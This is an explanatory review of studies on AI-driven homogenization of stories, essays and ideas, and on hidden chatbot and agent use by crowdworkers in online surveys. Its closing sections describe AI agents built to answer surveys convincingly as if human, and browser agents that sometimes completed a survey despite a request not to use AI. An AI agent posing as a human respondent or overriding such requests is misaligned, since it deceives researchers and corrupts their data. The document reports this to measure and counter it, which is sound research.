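The most familiar number in this research is a rise of about 10 percent in the similarity of AI-assisted stories, which Doshi and Hauser reported in 2024. Its meaning depends on how the experiment worked and what they divided by. It does not mean that the stories became a tenth more alike or that a tenth of the plots disappeared.

### Stories with one or five AI ideas

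Doshi and Hauser recruited writers in the United Kingdom through Prolific and randomly assigned each one to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. They also randomly assigned the writers to have no AI help (95 people), the option of one AI idea (100) or the option of up to five (98).

Writers with the option could click a button that sent GPT-4 a fixed request for a story idea on their topic, summarized in three sentences. They could read the idea but not copy and paste it. Of the 100 writers allowed one idea, 82 used the button, as did 93 of the 98 allowed up to five. The second group requested 2.55 ideas on average.

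A separate group of 600 people rated the stories on nine-point scales, and most read six stories each. One AI idea raised the average novelty rating by 5.4 percent, and up to five ideas raised it by 8.1 percent. Average ratings for usefulness, defined as a story's fit for its audience and its potential to become a publishable book, rose by 3.7 and 9.0 percent respectively.

The gains went mostly to people who had done badly on a short creativity test, in which they had to name ten words as different from one another as possible. The highest scorers gained almost nothing. Writers with AI access rated their own stories about the same as writers without it rated theirs.

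Doshi and Hauser scored each story's similarity to the rest of its group on a scale from 0 to 100. Stories by writers with access to one AI idea scored 0.87 points higher than unaided stories, and those by writers with access to five scored 0.72 points higher. The unaided stories' scores spanned 8.10 points from the least to the most typical. The often-quoted percentage expresses the increase as a share of that range, which is 10.7 percent for one idea and 8.9 percent for five.

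A range is an unusual base for a percentage, and it depends on only two stories, the one most like the rest and the one least like them. A single very odd story by an unaided writer would have widened the range and shrunk the percentage, even if every AI-assisted story had stayed the same. Liu and Shu's reanalysis divides by the typical spread instead, which gives a small to medium effect on the original measure.

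Doshi and Hauser also checked whether writers stayed close to the AI ideas they saw. They compared each story with the first AI idea its writer had requested or, if the writer had requested none, with a random AI idea on the same topic. Unaided stories had an average similarity score of 82.85, and stories by writers with AI access scored a little over 4 points higher, or about 5 percent. This percentage has a different base from the earlier one. If unaided stories resembled one another about as closely as they resembled the AI ideas, the 0.87-point rise in similarity between stories would be only about 1 percent of the average.

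Writers moved about 4 points closer to their own AI idea, but less than 1 point closer to one another. The measures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is probably because GPT-4 did not give everyone the same idea. People can rely heavily on AI without becoming much more alike if they use different suggestions. This may also be why access to five ideas improved the ratings more than access to one without increasing the similarity.

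The design's main weakness is that writers could do little with the AI. They could not change the request, ask for a revision or respond to what they got. A three-sentence summary also determines much of an eight-sentence story, and Doshi and Hauser suggest that the effect could be smaller in longer work. They paid no bonus for originality, and their writers weren't professionals.

The fixed request is the easiest of these limits to test. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, a 2025 extension of the experiment, replaced it with ten AI "personas". These produced 300 story plots, which were made available to some participants. The paper concludes that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same set-up rather than from a limit of the technology itself.

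Qu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Epitome*, repeated the original experiment in Chinese, mainly to demonstrate a platform they had built for running social science experiments with language models. They kept the three groups and the three topics. With AI help, novelty rose by 10 to 12 percent, usefulness by 11 percent and similarity by 9 to 11 percent. They do not state in the main text what the similarity figure is a percentage of, but the figure is so close to the original that the base is probably the same range.

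The match offers limited reassurance because only 31 people wrote stories, about ten per group. If the true effect is a *d* of 0.4, near the middle of Liu and Shu's estimates for the original measure, a comparison of ten unaided writers with 21 AI-assisted ones would reach statistical significance less than one time in five. The replication shows that the design works in another language but adds little evidence about the size of the effect.

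### Essays written with two kinds of model

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, which appeared a year before the story experiment, Padmakumar and He (2023) asked whether it matters which model people use. Through the freelancing website Upwork, they hired 38 native English speakers with writing or copyediting experience, who wrote opinion essays of about 300 words on topics such as the most important things students learn at school.

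In each session, a writer completed three essays on different topics, one alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT. GPT-3 was a base model, while InstructGPT was further trained on human feedback. With either model, writers pressed Tab to see five possible continuations of their text. They had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject all of them. The sessions produced 100 essays of each kind, ten on each of ten topics.

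To compare arguments as well as wording, Padmakumar and He had another language model summarize each essay as a list of about seven key points. They then scored the overlap between essays with Rouge-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between.

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the essay that the model wrote | none | 36% | 32% |
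| Average similarity of key points between essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were distinct | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Share of five-word phrases that were distinct | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Similarity among the five suggestions offered | none | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The share of distinct key points depends on how similar two points must be to count as one. The table shows the results for one of the four similarity cutoffs that Padmakumar and He tried. The InstructGPT essays had the lowest share at all four.

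With either model, writers asked for suggestions about nine times per essay and accepted about 70 percent of the time. Yet only the InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than the unaided ones. This may be because InstructGPT's five suggestions resembled one another far more than GPT-3's did (bottom row of the table). A model that keeps offering nearly the same continuation will probably offer it to other writers on the same topic too. Preference tuning probably caused the repetition, but InstructGPT was also trained to follow instructions, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

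The software recorded every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could tell which words came from the model and which from the writer. Phrases recurred in the writers' own text no more often with AI help than without it, and the extra repetition came from InstructGPT's text. The recurring phrases in unaided essays were mostly filler, such as "in my opinion the most". Those in the InstructGPT essays more often restated the topic. For example, "selfish to pursue risky sports" appeared 11 times.

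Padmakumar and He were fairly optimistic about this, since people who keep writing as before are less likely to start a feedback loop with the model. But they warned that repeated use might have a different effect from a single session. De Rooij and Biskjaer later found signs that the narrowing outlasts AI use, which gives that warning more weight.

Base models may also cause some narrowing. The GPT-3 essays fell between the other two groups on every measure of variety in the table. The similarity of key points rose by about 0.004 with GPT-3 and 0.012 with InstructGPT, so the base model showed about a third of the tuned model's effect. An effect that small could easily go undetected with 100 essays per group from only 38 people. Most writers contributed several essays to each group, so there were fewer than 100 independent observations per group.

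The models were already old by the end of 2023, and few people now write with a base model. The experiment is still useful because the writers, topics and screen were the same in both AI groups. The gap between the groups therefore shows that the amount of narrowing depends on the model and not only on people's habit of accepting suggestions.

### Indian writers and American suggestions

Sourati and colleagues expect that if AI pulls everyone toward the same kind of writing, it will resemble the writing of wealthy English-speaking societies. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha tested this in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in their own country since birth.

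Each participant wrote four short texts in English. Three were about their favorite food, celebrity, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, got gray autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with the Tab key. The prompt to the model included the topic but didn't mention any country. For food, the first suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and for the festival it was always Christmas.

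Without AI, an Indian and an American essay on the same topic had an average cosine similarity of 0.48. When both writers had AI suggestions, the average rose to 0.54 (*d* = 0.44). Essays also became more alike within each country, but the effect was smaller (*d* = 0.26 in India and 0.33 in the United States).

AI could have made Indian and American essays more similar by moving Indians toward Americans, Americans toward Indians, or both toward something else. To find out which, Agarwal and colleagues compared AI-assisted essays from each country with unaided essays from the other. AI-assisted Indian essays were closer to unaided American essays than unaided Indian essays were (*d* = 0.22). AI-assisted American essays also moved closer to unaided Indian ones, but by less (*d* = 0.12). The researchers concluded that the drift was mainly toward American style.

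This is a reasonable reading, but the evidence for the direction of the shift is weaker than the evidence that the gap narrowed. The evidence for direction rests on the difference between two small effects. The Indian participants also relied more on the AI, which supplied 53 percent of their text compared with 42 percent for the Americans, so they might have moved further even if the suggestions had been equally foreign to both groups. Agarwal and colleagues treat the heavier use as part of the finding, because people in countries that trust AI more will be more exposed to its writing patterns.

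The significance tests also make the results look more certain than they are. The comparison between countries used 6,960 pairs of essays, but only 118 people wrote the essays, and one unusual essay can appear in more than 30 pairs. Treating the pairs as independent observations makes the margin of error much too small.

A second test is less affected by this problem. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to guess from an essay's embedding whether its author was Indian or American. It was right 90.6 percent of the time for unaided essays and 83.5 percent for AI-assisted ones. For the emails alone, accuracy dropped from 82.9 to 60 percent. Always guessing the larger group would have been right 55 percent of the time, so the AI-assisted emails contained few reliable clues to the writer's country.

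The email result suggests that the change goes beyond replacing Indian foods and festivals with Western ones, since a request for leave rarely mentions either. But it doesn't show that the emails became American, because the model often suggested stock phrases such as "finds you well", and a shared template would make the two groups' emails just as hard to tell apart.

Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence either. AI reduced grammatical errors by a similar amount in both countries, and the reduction was statistically significant only for the Americans. This counts against the idea that AI mainly corrects second-language writers' mistakes and leaves the rest of their writing alone.

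The essays show more clearly what went missing. An unaided essay on Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps, while one written with AI suggestions ended with "a time filled with happiness and warmth". An unaided essay on biryani mentioned the Malabar style and nutmeg, while an AI-assisted one praised "rich flavors and spices". Agarwal and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate a pattern they found when reading the essays, so the examples can't show how common it was.

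There is less evidence that people changed their actual choices. Sushi was the favorite food in three AI-assisted Indian essays and in no unaided ones. Among Indian participants, 54 percent of those who wrote without AI chose an Indian public figure, compared with 44 percent of those who used it. The share who wrote about Christmas barely differed. The groups had 24 and 36 people, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

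This set-up probably encourages drift more than a chatbot does, because autocomplete users can't tell the model where they live or what they want. But the Indian participants were English speakers on an international work platform. They were probably more familiar with American culture than most Indians, so their writing had less room to drift.

### Student essays that AI rewrote

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) examined the structure of essays, whereas the essay experiments so far measured similarity of wording or meaning. It used 1,375 student essays from a public collection, each on either the advantages of limiting car use or the US Electoral College. GPT-5-mini, a newer model than those in the earlier experiments, rewrote every essay three times, once to improve it, once to strengthen its argument with counterarguments and rebuttals, and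 once in the model's own way.

A larger model, GPT-5, scored each version from 1 to 5 on five structural traits. The table shows how the variance of the scores changed compared with the original essays. A minus sign means the essays became more alike.

| Trait | Improve it | Strengthen the argument | Rewrite it your own way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical links within and between paragraphs | −78% | −68% | −69% |
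| Departure from standard essay structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Layers of reasoning behind each claim | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between general claims and examples | +36% | +41% | +31% |

In the top row, which shows the largest narrowing, nearly all the variance disappeared because disjointed essays became coherent. Inoshita and colleagues divided the original essays into thirds by how well their paragraphs connected. After the simple request for improvement, the weakest third rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07, and the strongest third from 3.49 to 4.12. Teachers could no longer use coherence to tell students apart, but the change would do readers very little harm.

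The pattern was different for originality of structure, where the 505 essays with the lowest scores rose from 1.00 to 1.72, while the 34 most original ones fell from 2.86 to 2.05. In the most original essays, the AI seems to have replaced unusual structures with standard ones. Some of the change in both groups would happen anyway, because essays picked for extreme scores tend to get less extreme scores when a new version is scored. GPT-5 scored each version three times, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

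The third row shows that the same model narrowed variation in depth of reasoning when the request was vague and widened it when the request was specific, on both topics. Inoshita and colleagues take this as proof that homogenization depends on how people use AI and is not inherent in it. But all three requests narrowed variation in the first two traits, so a better prompt removed only part of the effect.

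The main weakness of this study is that no students used AI in it. The researchers sent finished essays to the model and kept every change it made, whereas a student might reject half of them. The results therefore apply when people hand over a whole draft and accept the new version unread, which certainly happens but is close to the worst case.

The scoring may also be biased, because GPT-5 judged text from a smaller model by the same company, and earlier research that Inoshita and colleagues cite found that language models can favor machine-written text. If GPT-5 gives a 4 to almost any fluent, well-connected essay, some of the convergence comes from the scorer. The scores also don't measure what an essay argues. Two essays could get the same marks on every trait while one defends the Electoral College and the other calls for abolishing it, so the data don't fully support the phrase "student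 thinking" in the title.

### Toys and other ideas

A loss of variety should matter most in brainstorming, because a group that wants many ideas gains nothing from repeated ones. Anderson and colleagues compared people using ChatGPT with people using a deck of creativity cards, and found less variety across the ChatGPT users' ideas. They attributed this to the model giving similar ideas to different people, according to Inoshita and colleagues' review of earlier work.

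ChatGPT and the creativity cards both gave people something to react to, so the difference can't come merely from having a prompt. But the cards are designed to push people away from obvious ideas. Without a group that had no help, there is no way to tell how much of the gap came from ChatGPT narrowing the ideas and how much from the cards widening them.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) found a larger difference when they reanalyzed Lee and Chung's data on toy ideas. Only 6 percent of the AI-aided ideas were unique, compared with 100 percent of the human ones, according to the research review *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025).

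"Unique" here means that an idea did not overlap with others, judged by semantic similarity (how close the ideas were in meaning). If two people have the same idea, neither counts as unique.

The 6 percent is the share of ideas that matched no other, so it doesn't show how many different ideas remained. A group of 100 ideas with six unique ones would score 6 percent however the other 94 overlapped. If those 94 formed 47 matching pairs, the group would still have 53 different ideas. If they were all versions of one idea, it would have seven.

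A shared task can make different ideas look alike, but it can't fully explain the overlap among the AI-aided ideas, because the human ideas answered the same task and none of them overlapped. Some of the overlap could come from style, since AI-aided descriptions of different toys may be written in a similar way, and embeddings pick up style as well as meaning.

The human coders in Anderson and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, detected no change in the number of unique ideas. The two studies differed in the task, the comparison group and the method of matching ideas, any of which could explain part of the gap. The 6 percent figure is best treated as an extreme result from one task rather than a typical one.

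We also can't tell from greater overlap between people's ideas whether each idea is better or worse. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes a crowdsourcing challenge in which people working without AI proposed more novel solutions than human-AI teams, while the AI-assisted solutions scored higher on feasibility and value. In the story experiment, however, AI help raised the novelty ratings. Whether AI makes a single piece of work seem more original seems to depend on the task and on who is doing it, and the amateurs writing eight-sentence stories had more room to improve.

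### What the experiments show together

De Rooij and Biskjaer conducted a meta-analysis, a weighted average of the effects found in 19 studies. According to Dolan's (2026) news report, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, the studies came from 18 articles published between 2022 and early 2026, and each had to compare people using generative AI with people working without it. The studies supplied 61 effect sizes, about three per study. Because results from the same study tend to resemble one another, de Rooij and Biskjaer used a three-level model, which separates the variation within studies from the variation between them.

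The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of *d* = 0.334. The effect persisted across different analyses, and publication bias, journals' tendency to favor positive results, did not explain it.

If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.334 means that the average AI-assisted piece is more similar to the rest of its group than about 63 percent of unaided pieces are to theirs. With no effect, that figure would be 50 percent. In a random pair of one AI-assisted piece and one unaided piece, the AI-assisted one would be more typical of its group about 59 percent of the time. The two sets of scores overlap by about 87 percent, so many people who use AI still write something less typical than many people who don't.

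The figure can't be converted into a number of lost ideas, and a small effect on average similarity can hide a larger loss in a big population. In an invented example, people without AI each pick at random from 1,000 equally likely ideas, and people with AI from only 500. Groups of 100 would produce about 95 and 91 different ideas, a gap that an experiment could easily miss. Among 10,000 people, the totals would be almost exactly 1,000 and 500. The example shows why de Rooij and Biskjaer can call the effect small and still worry about what happens when millions of people use similar systems.

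The precision of 0.334 is a little misleading, because some studies used embeddings and others used human ratings of variety, which don't measure the same thing. Liu and Shu's reanalysis showed that the choice of embedding model and how texts are compared can greatly change an effect size. If more of the 19 studies had compared texts in pairs, the average might well have been higher, even if people had written the same texts.

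De Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the studies by task into open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip; idea generation for a specific problem, such as improving public transportation; writing; and visual art. The narrowing was strongest in idea generation, and they found no strong evidence of differences among the other three. This fits the toy result, although that result is still an outlier in size.

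According to Dolan, people probably rely more on the model's predictable suggestions when they have a defined problem to solve. Someone asked to improve a bus service needs a proposal that would work, and a chatbot immediately supplies sensible ones, such as an app with live arrival times. That person has less reason to look further than someone playing a game where strange answers are welcome. Another possibility is that unaided people already give many of the same answers in the paperclip exercise, such as a hook or a bookmark, which would leave less variety for AI to remove. The average is consistent with both explanations.

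The meta-analysis covers mostly text and LLMs, with little on music or systems that adapt to their users. It also includes a few comparisons of real essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and some tests of people who had stopped using AI. Both suggested narrowing, but there were too few of them for a firm estimate.

People working alone are the natural baseline for an experiment, but outside the laboratory, people without a chatbot often consult a search engine, a textbook or a colleague, which also give many people the same suggestions. An effect of 0.334 over working alone could shrink or disappear if the comparison were with a web search that sends everyone to the same page.

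Nguyen and colleagues criticize the existing studies for testing only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and users. In most of the experiments here, everyone in the AI group used the same model, often with the same hidden request. These experiments therefore measure the average effect of giving a whole group the same help at once, which is the situation most likely to make its members' work alike.

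## Answers from crowdworkers who use chatbots

Crowdworkers can use a chatbot even when a study provides no AI tool, and many don't tell the researcher. Researchers usually want to know how people differ. In a survey about immigration, for example, angry and eccentric answers matter as much as typical ones, but a chatbot is less likely to write the angry and eccentric ones.

Crowdwork also supplies data for building AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in computing fields. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 38 had done so to train machine learning models, so uniform answers could also end up in later models. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed answers they believed came from an LLM. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

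How much variety a study loses depends on how many answers involve a chatbot and how much more alike those answers are than the ones people wrote themselves. Both are hard to measure because researchers rarely know for certain which answers involved a chatbot.

### Summaries of medical research

An early estimate of chatbot use by crowdworkers came from Mechanical Turk in June 2023. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers a dollar to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. They picked this task partly because it is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about tasks such as labeling photographs.

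To detect AI text, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that here estimated the probability that an LLM had written a given summary. They trained it on the original abstracts, summaries that workers had written for a 2019 study, and 320 summaries that ChatGPT produced from the same instructions. The classifier was right 99 percent of the time on test examples, and 97 percent when it had not seen the abstract before.

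The researchers then ran it on 46 new summaries. They counted 21 (46 percent) when the cutoff was a probability of 50 percent, and 15 (33 percent) when it was 98 percent. The often-quoted range of 33 to 46 percent therefore reflects the choice of cutoff. Because the sample was small, the margins of error run from 20 to 61 percent.

Veselovsky and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific in July 2023. They estimated that about a third of the 168 workers who got no instructions about AI used an LLM. The estimate from GPTZero, a commercial detector, was 28.5 percent.

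The researchers then randomly divided 720 workers into nine groups to test ways of discouraging AI use. Some workers got a direct request not to use it, some got a vaguer request to use their own words, and some got neither. The researchers combined each of these with a normal page, a page that showed the abstract as an image, or a page that blocked copying and pasting. Estimated use was 27.6 percent with no request and no obstacle, and 15.9 percent with the direct request and the image. Blocking copying and pasting worked about as well as the image, and the vaguer request made little difference.

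Asking workers afterward didn't reveal everyone who had used AI. The researchers had strong evidence that 31 workers had used it, such as summaries submitted faster than anyone could plausibly have read the abstract and typed a response. Only 11 of the 31 admitted it.

The summaries that the classifier labeled as AI-written were much more alike than those it labeled as human, scoring 45.6 percent against 27.1 percent on a measure of shared word sequences. They also kept more of the key terms describing a medical study's participants, treatment and results (40.1 percent against 31.2 percent).

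Some of the extra similarity may come from greater accuracy. Two summaries that both name the vaccine, the children who received it and the outcome will share more words than two that each leave something out. That helps anyone who needs good summaries, but the 2019 study used the task to find out what information people lose when they pass a message on, and AI-written summaries can't show that.

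The classifier makes the gap in similarity hard to interpret. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West attributed its high accuracy to a lack of variety in ChatGPT's summaries. It picked out texts that resemble ChatGPT's usual output, and such texts will also resemble one another. If a worker had asked for an unusual style or heavily rewritten the result, the classifier was more likely to label the summary as human. This would make AI-assisted summaries seem more uniform than they were. Random mistakes would instead narrow the gap by mixing the two groups.

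Detectors probably miss many cases in which people use AI only to polish their writing. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, took answers from three surveys conducted before 2020 and had LLMs either revise them or write new ones. They scored each detector by how often it rated an AI answer as more suspicious than a human one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best existing detector for each survey scored 0.81 to 0.93 on answers LLMs wrote from scratch, but only 0.64 to 0.74 on revised ones.

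Unlike those general detectors, the classifier for medical summaries was trained for its task. But its machine examples were also written entirely by ChatGPT, without a human draft to work from. The "human" group in such a study may therefore include people who wrote their own answer and had a chatbot tidy it up. The study mainly compares people who gave the whole task to a chatbot with everyone else.

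### Survey answers about social groups

In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed Prolific participants, 34 percent of whom said they had used LLMs to help answer open-ended survey questions. According to Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, an article from Stanford's business school, the survey covered about 800 people, and fewer than 10 percent used LLMs very frequently. The most common reason for using LLMs was needing help to express their thoughts.

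To find out how AI might change survey data, Zhang and colleagues compared LLM-generated answers with human answers from three studies conducted before ChatGPT's release. The LLM answers were more uniform and more positive, especially on sensitive questions about social groups. The human answers contained more concrete and emotional language, and more dehumanizing language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans.

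A study of prejudice needs those unpleasant answers. Zulkey gives the example of employees using AI to answer a workplace diversity survey. Because everyone had only nice things to say, the employer might conclude that discrimination isn't a problem.

Zhang and colleagues compared text from a model with text from people, rather than people who used AI with people who didn't, so the two findings together don't show that a third of survey answers are now this bland. The simulation best represents someone who pastes in the question and submits whatever comes back. A participant who types "I'm worried about rents, help me put this better" gives the model an opinion to work with, and the answer may still differ from everyone else's. Also, most of the 34 percent of people who used AI did so only some of the time, so that figure is not the share of answers written with AI.

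Uneven AI use could distort comparisons between groups even if total use is modest. Men, Black participants, Republicans, college graduates and newer Prolific members were more likely to report using AI. Suppose Republicans and Democrats held equally harsh views of each other, but more Republicans had a chatbot write their answers. The Republicans would then look more tolerant and united than the Democrats, even if AI had changed nobody's opinion.

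### A survey about drones

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) collected real participants' answers and some evidence of which ones involved AI. In July and August 2025, they surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy, using software that recorded every copy and paste. They flagged anyone who said they had used AI, anyone who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, and anyone who pasted something for every open-ended question.

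On the same five-minute survey, 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk were flagged. Across these two groups and two more from Prolific, one given a longer survey and one asked to avoid AI, 46 people were flagged and 153 were not.

An attention check asked whom participants would most like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 flagged people named a scientist or technologist, and several chose Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other 153 gave such an answer. The largest share of them chose someone they knew, such as a close friend or a relative who had died.

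On how drone operators should handle personal data, the flagged answers were more alike than the rest, with an average cosine similarity of 0.535 compared with 0.347. Yet a typical flagged answer covered four themes, while a typical unflagged one covered one. This is possible because a chatbot can give everyone a similar list of privacy safeguards, whereas people tend to mention the one thing that bothers them. Unflagged participants asked for their data to be deleted nearly three times as often as flagged ones. A drone company that relied on the flagged answers would see more concerns but underestimate how much people care about deletion.

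Flagged answers were also longer, typically 31 words compared with 12. Liu and Shu showed that length alone raises similarity scores with some embedding models, so the difference in length may account for part of the gap in similarity.

More seriously, AI use and platform are almost impossible to separate in these data. By the reported percentages, 41 of the 46 flagged people came from Mechanical Turk, compared with 8 of the other 153. Any difference between the platforms' workers will therefore look like an effect of AI. About 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together. People who share a workplace or a set of instructions could give similar answers without using AI.

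Low effort is another possible explanation. Only 67.4 percent of flagged participants passed a simple reading check, compared with 90.9 percent of the others, although all the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used AI for the written questions and clicked through the rest carelessly. Flagged participants were also more comfortable with drones filming them in private spaces such as bedrooms. Those answers could have come from a chatbot, but they could just as easily have come from random clicking.

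Careless answering on Mechanical Turk is older than ChatGPT. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes studies from 2018 to 2023 by the researcher Litman, which found that low-quality data there probably came from people rather than bots.

A cleaner test would compare AI users with non-users on one platform, but this survey had only five flagged people on Prolific and eight unflagged people on Mechanical Turk. The survey shows that a sample full of pasted answers is more uniform, but not how uniform the same people's answers would have been without a chatbot.

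### Why estimates of AI use disagree

Published estimates of AI use in online research range from under 1 percent to more than 80 percent, largely because they count different things. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish a person who gets help from a chatbot from an AI agent, a program that can use a web browser and complete a survey itself. They also distinguish an agent that completes a survey after someone sends it the link from one that keeps an account on a survey platform and takes part without human involvement.

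Several teams have tried to measure one or other of these.

- Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, logged copying and pasting in a pilot study.
- Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms.
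- *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports a similar search on seven platforms with different tests.
- Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched workers' ChatGPT histories with records of the studies they had taken.

| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
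| Veselovsky and colleagues, Mechanical Turk | Summaries that a classifier labeled as AI-written | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, Prolific | Estimated share of AI-written summaries, with no instructions about AI | 33–35% |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who said they had used an LLM on open-ended questions | 34% |
| Rilla and colleagues | People who copied or pasted anything on one page | 45% |
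| Xu and Malkin | People with suspicious pasting or who admitted AI use | 8% on Prolific, 83.7% on Mechanical Turk |
| Gordon and colleagues | Responses that appeared to come from a program | 11–16% on Mechanical Turk, at most 1% elsewhere |
| *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding* | People who failed tests designed to catch agents | 6–41%, depending on the platform |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions in which ChatGPT contributed to an answer | 1% |

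The 45 percent is an upper limit, because some of those people may have pasted their own words or copied a term to look it up. Rilla and colleagues present the figure as an illustration. In their main study, which blocked pasting and added other safeguards, 4.7 percent tried to copy or paste.

The dispute over agents began in November 2025, when Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, described an AI agent he had built to answer surveys. In the abstract, reproduced in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he calls LLMs a "severe, potentially existential threat" to online surveys. He showed that an agent could answer convincingly, but not that many agents were taking surveys. Rothschild and colleagues argue that an agent would also need a believable account history and would have to pass identity and device checks, which Westwood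 did not test.

The finding of at most 1 percent outside Mechanical Turk is about agents, so it doesn't contradict the much higher estimates of how many crowdworkers get help from chatbots. The study also has a conflict of interest. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded it, employs two of its authors and built the detection tool. The tool made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by agents and 124 completed by people, but Westwood objects that outsiders can't check it because Prolific hasn't released it.

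Even the responses the tool flagged on Mechanical Turk may not have come from LLMs. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, like answers from old-fashioned survey bots, whereas the chatbots Gordon's team tested did better than people on nearly every measure.

The rival estimate of 6 to 41 percent relies on tests with a false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent, measured on people who took them in person. The rate could be higher online, because people rushing through a survey at home probably pay less attention than people who know a researcher is nearby. Other evidence of agents has proved weak. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, researchers who had suspected bots in one of their Prolific datasets concede that the patterns they relied on could not establish that bots were present.

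Sehgal and colleagues' study is the most useful for judging whether chatbots helped with answers, because it didn't depend on workers' honesty or on software that guesses from writing style. It covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026 by 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The study used an LLM to check any ChatGPT messages sent during a Prolific task and classify whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. The LLM's classifications matched a human's 88 percent of the time on a sample of 100 tasks.

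Over that period, 68 percent of these workers had used ChatGPT's help at least once, although it contributed to only 1 percent of their submissions. The average worker had made about 1,750 submissions, and so had many chances to use a chatbot at least once. Twenty-one people made 64 percent of the submissions that ChatGPT contributed to.

The true rate could be somewhat higher, because about three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services, which the study didn't track. It could also be somewhat lower, because weekly ChatGPT users probably use it more than the average worker does. People willing to share their chat histories may also differ from those who aren't.

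A rough calculation shows how much the rate of AI use matters for variety. It assumes that Xu and Malkin's similarity scores apply everywhere and that a pair of one assisted and one unassisted answer scores halfway between an assisted pair and an unassisted pair. Average similarity would then rise from 0.347 with no AI use to 0.349 if 1 percent of answers were assisted, 0.362 at 8 percent and 0.504 at 83.7 percent. At the rate Sehgal and colleagues found, hardly any study would detect the difference.

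But that rate averages many kinds of task, including quick ratings and choices that take less effort than opening a chatbot. In *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, Lin (2026) considers text-heavy tasks the most vulnerable, and these are also where researchers look for variety in what people write. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 55 percent of the affected submissions included AI help with something personal or subjective, such as an attitude or preference.

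Chatbot answers can also make an experiment's effect look smaller. According to Sehgal and colleagues, one team estimated that AI help in 10 percent of responses would shrink a treatment effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. That is the drop one would expect if the treatment had no effect on the AI-assisted responses.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Asking people not to use AI takes little effort, but it is hard to tell how well it works. In Xu and Malkin's survey, flagged AI use on Prolific fell from 8 percent to zero after such a request. With 50 people in each group, that is a drop from four people to none, which could be chance. In the medical summaries, the direct request also had a drawback, because workers who got it kept fewer key terms, even in summaries that the classifier labeled as human. One possible reason is that more of the "human" summaries written without the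 request had AI help that the classifier missed.

Blocking copy and paste can replace AI answers with other bad data. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29.4 percent of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about combining data. Another 13.7 percent sent no keystroke data, which suggests they had disabled the tracking software. The researchers recommend allowing copy and paste and recording its use, because the record helps identify AI answers.

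Requests to answer without AI may work better on some agents than on people. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three browser agents to complete their survey. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude completed the ordinary version in 17 of 30 attempts, but never completed the version with the request. Perplexity's agent completed the ordinary version 21 times and the version with the request 7 times. Agents have changed quickly since then, and a determined user could choose one that doesn't refuse.

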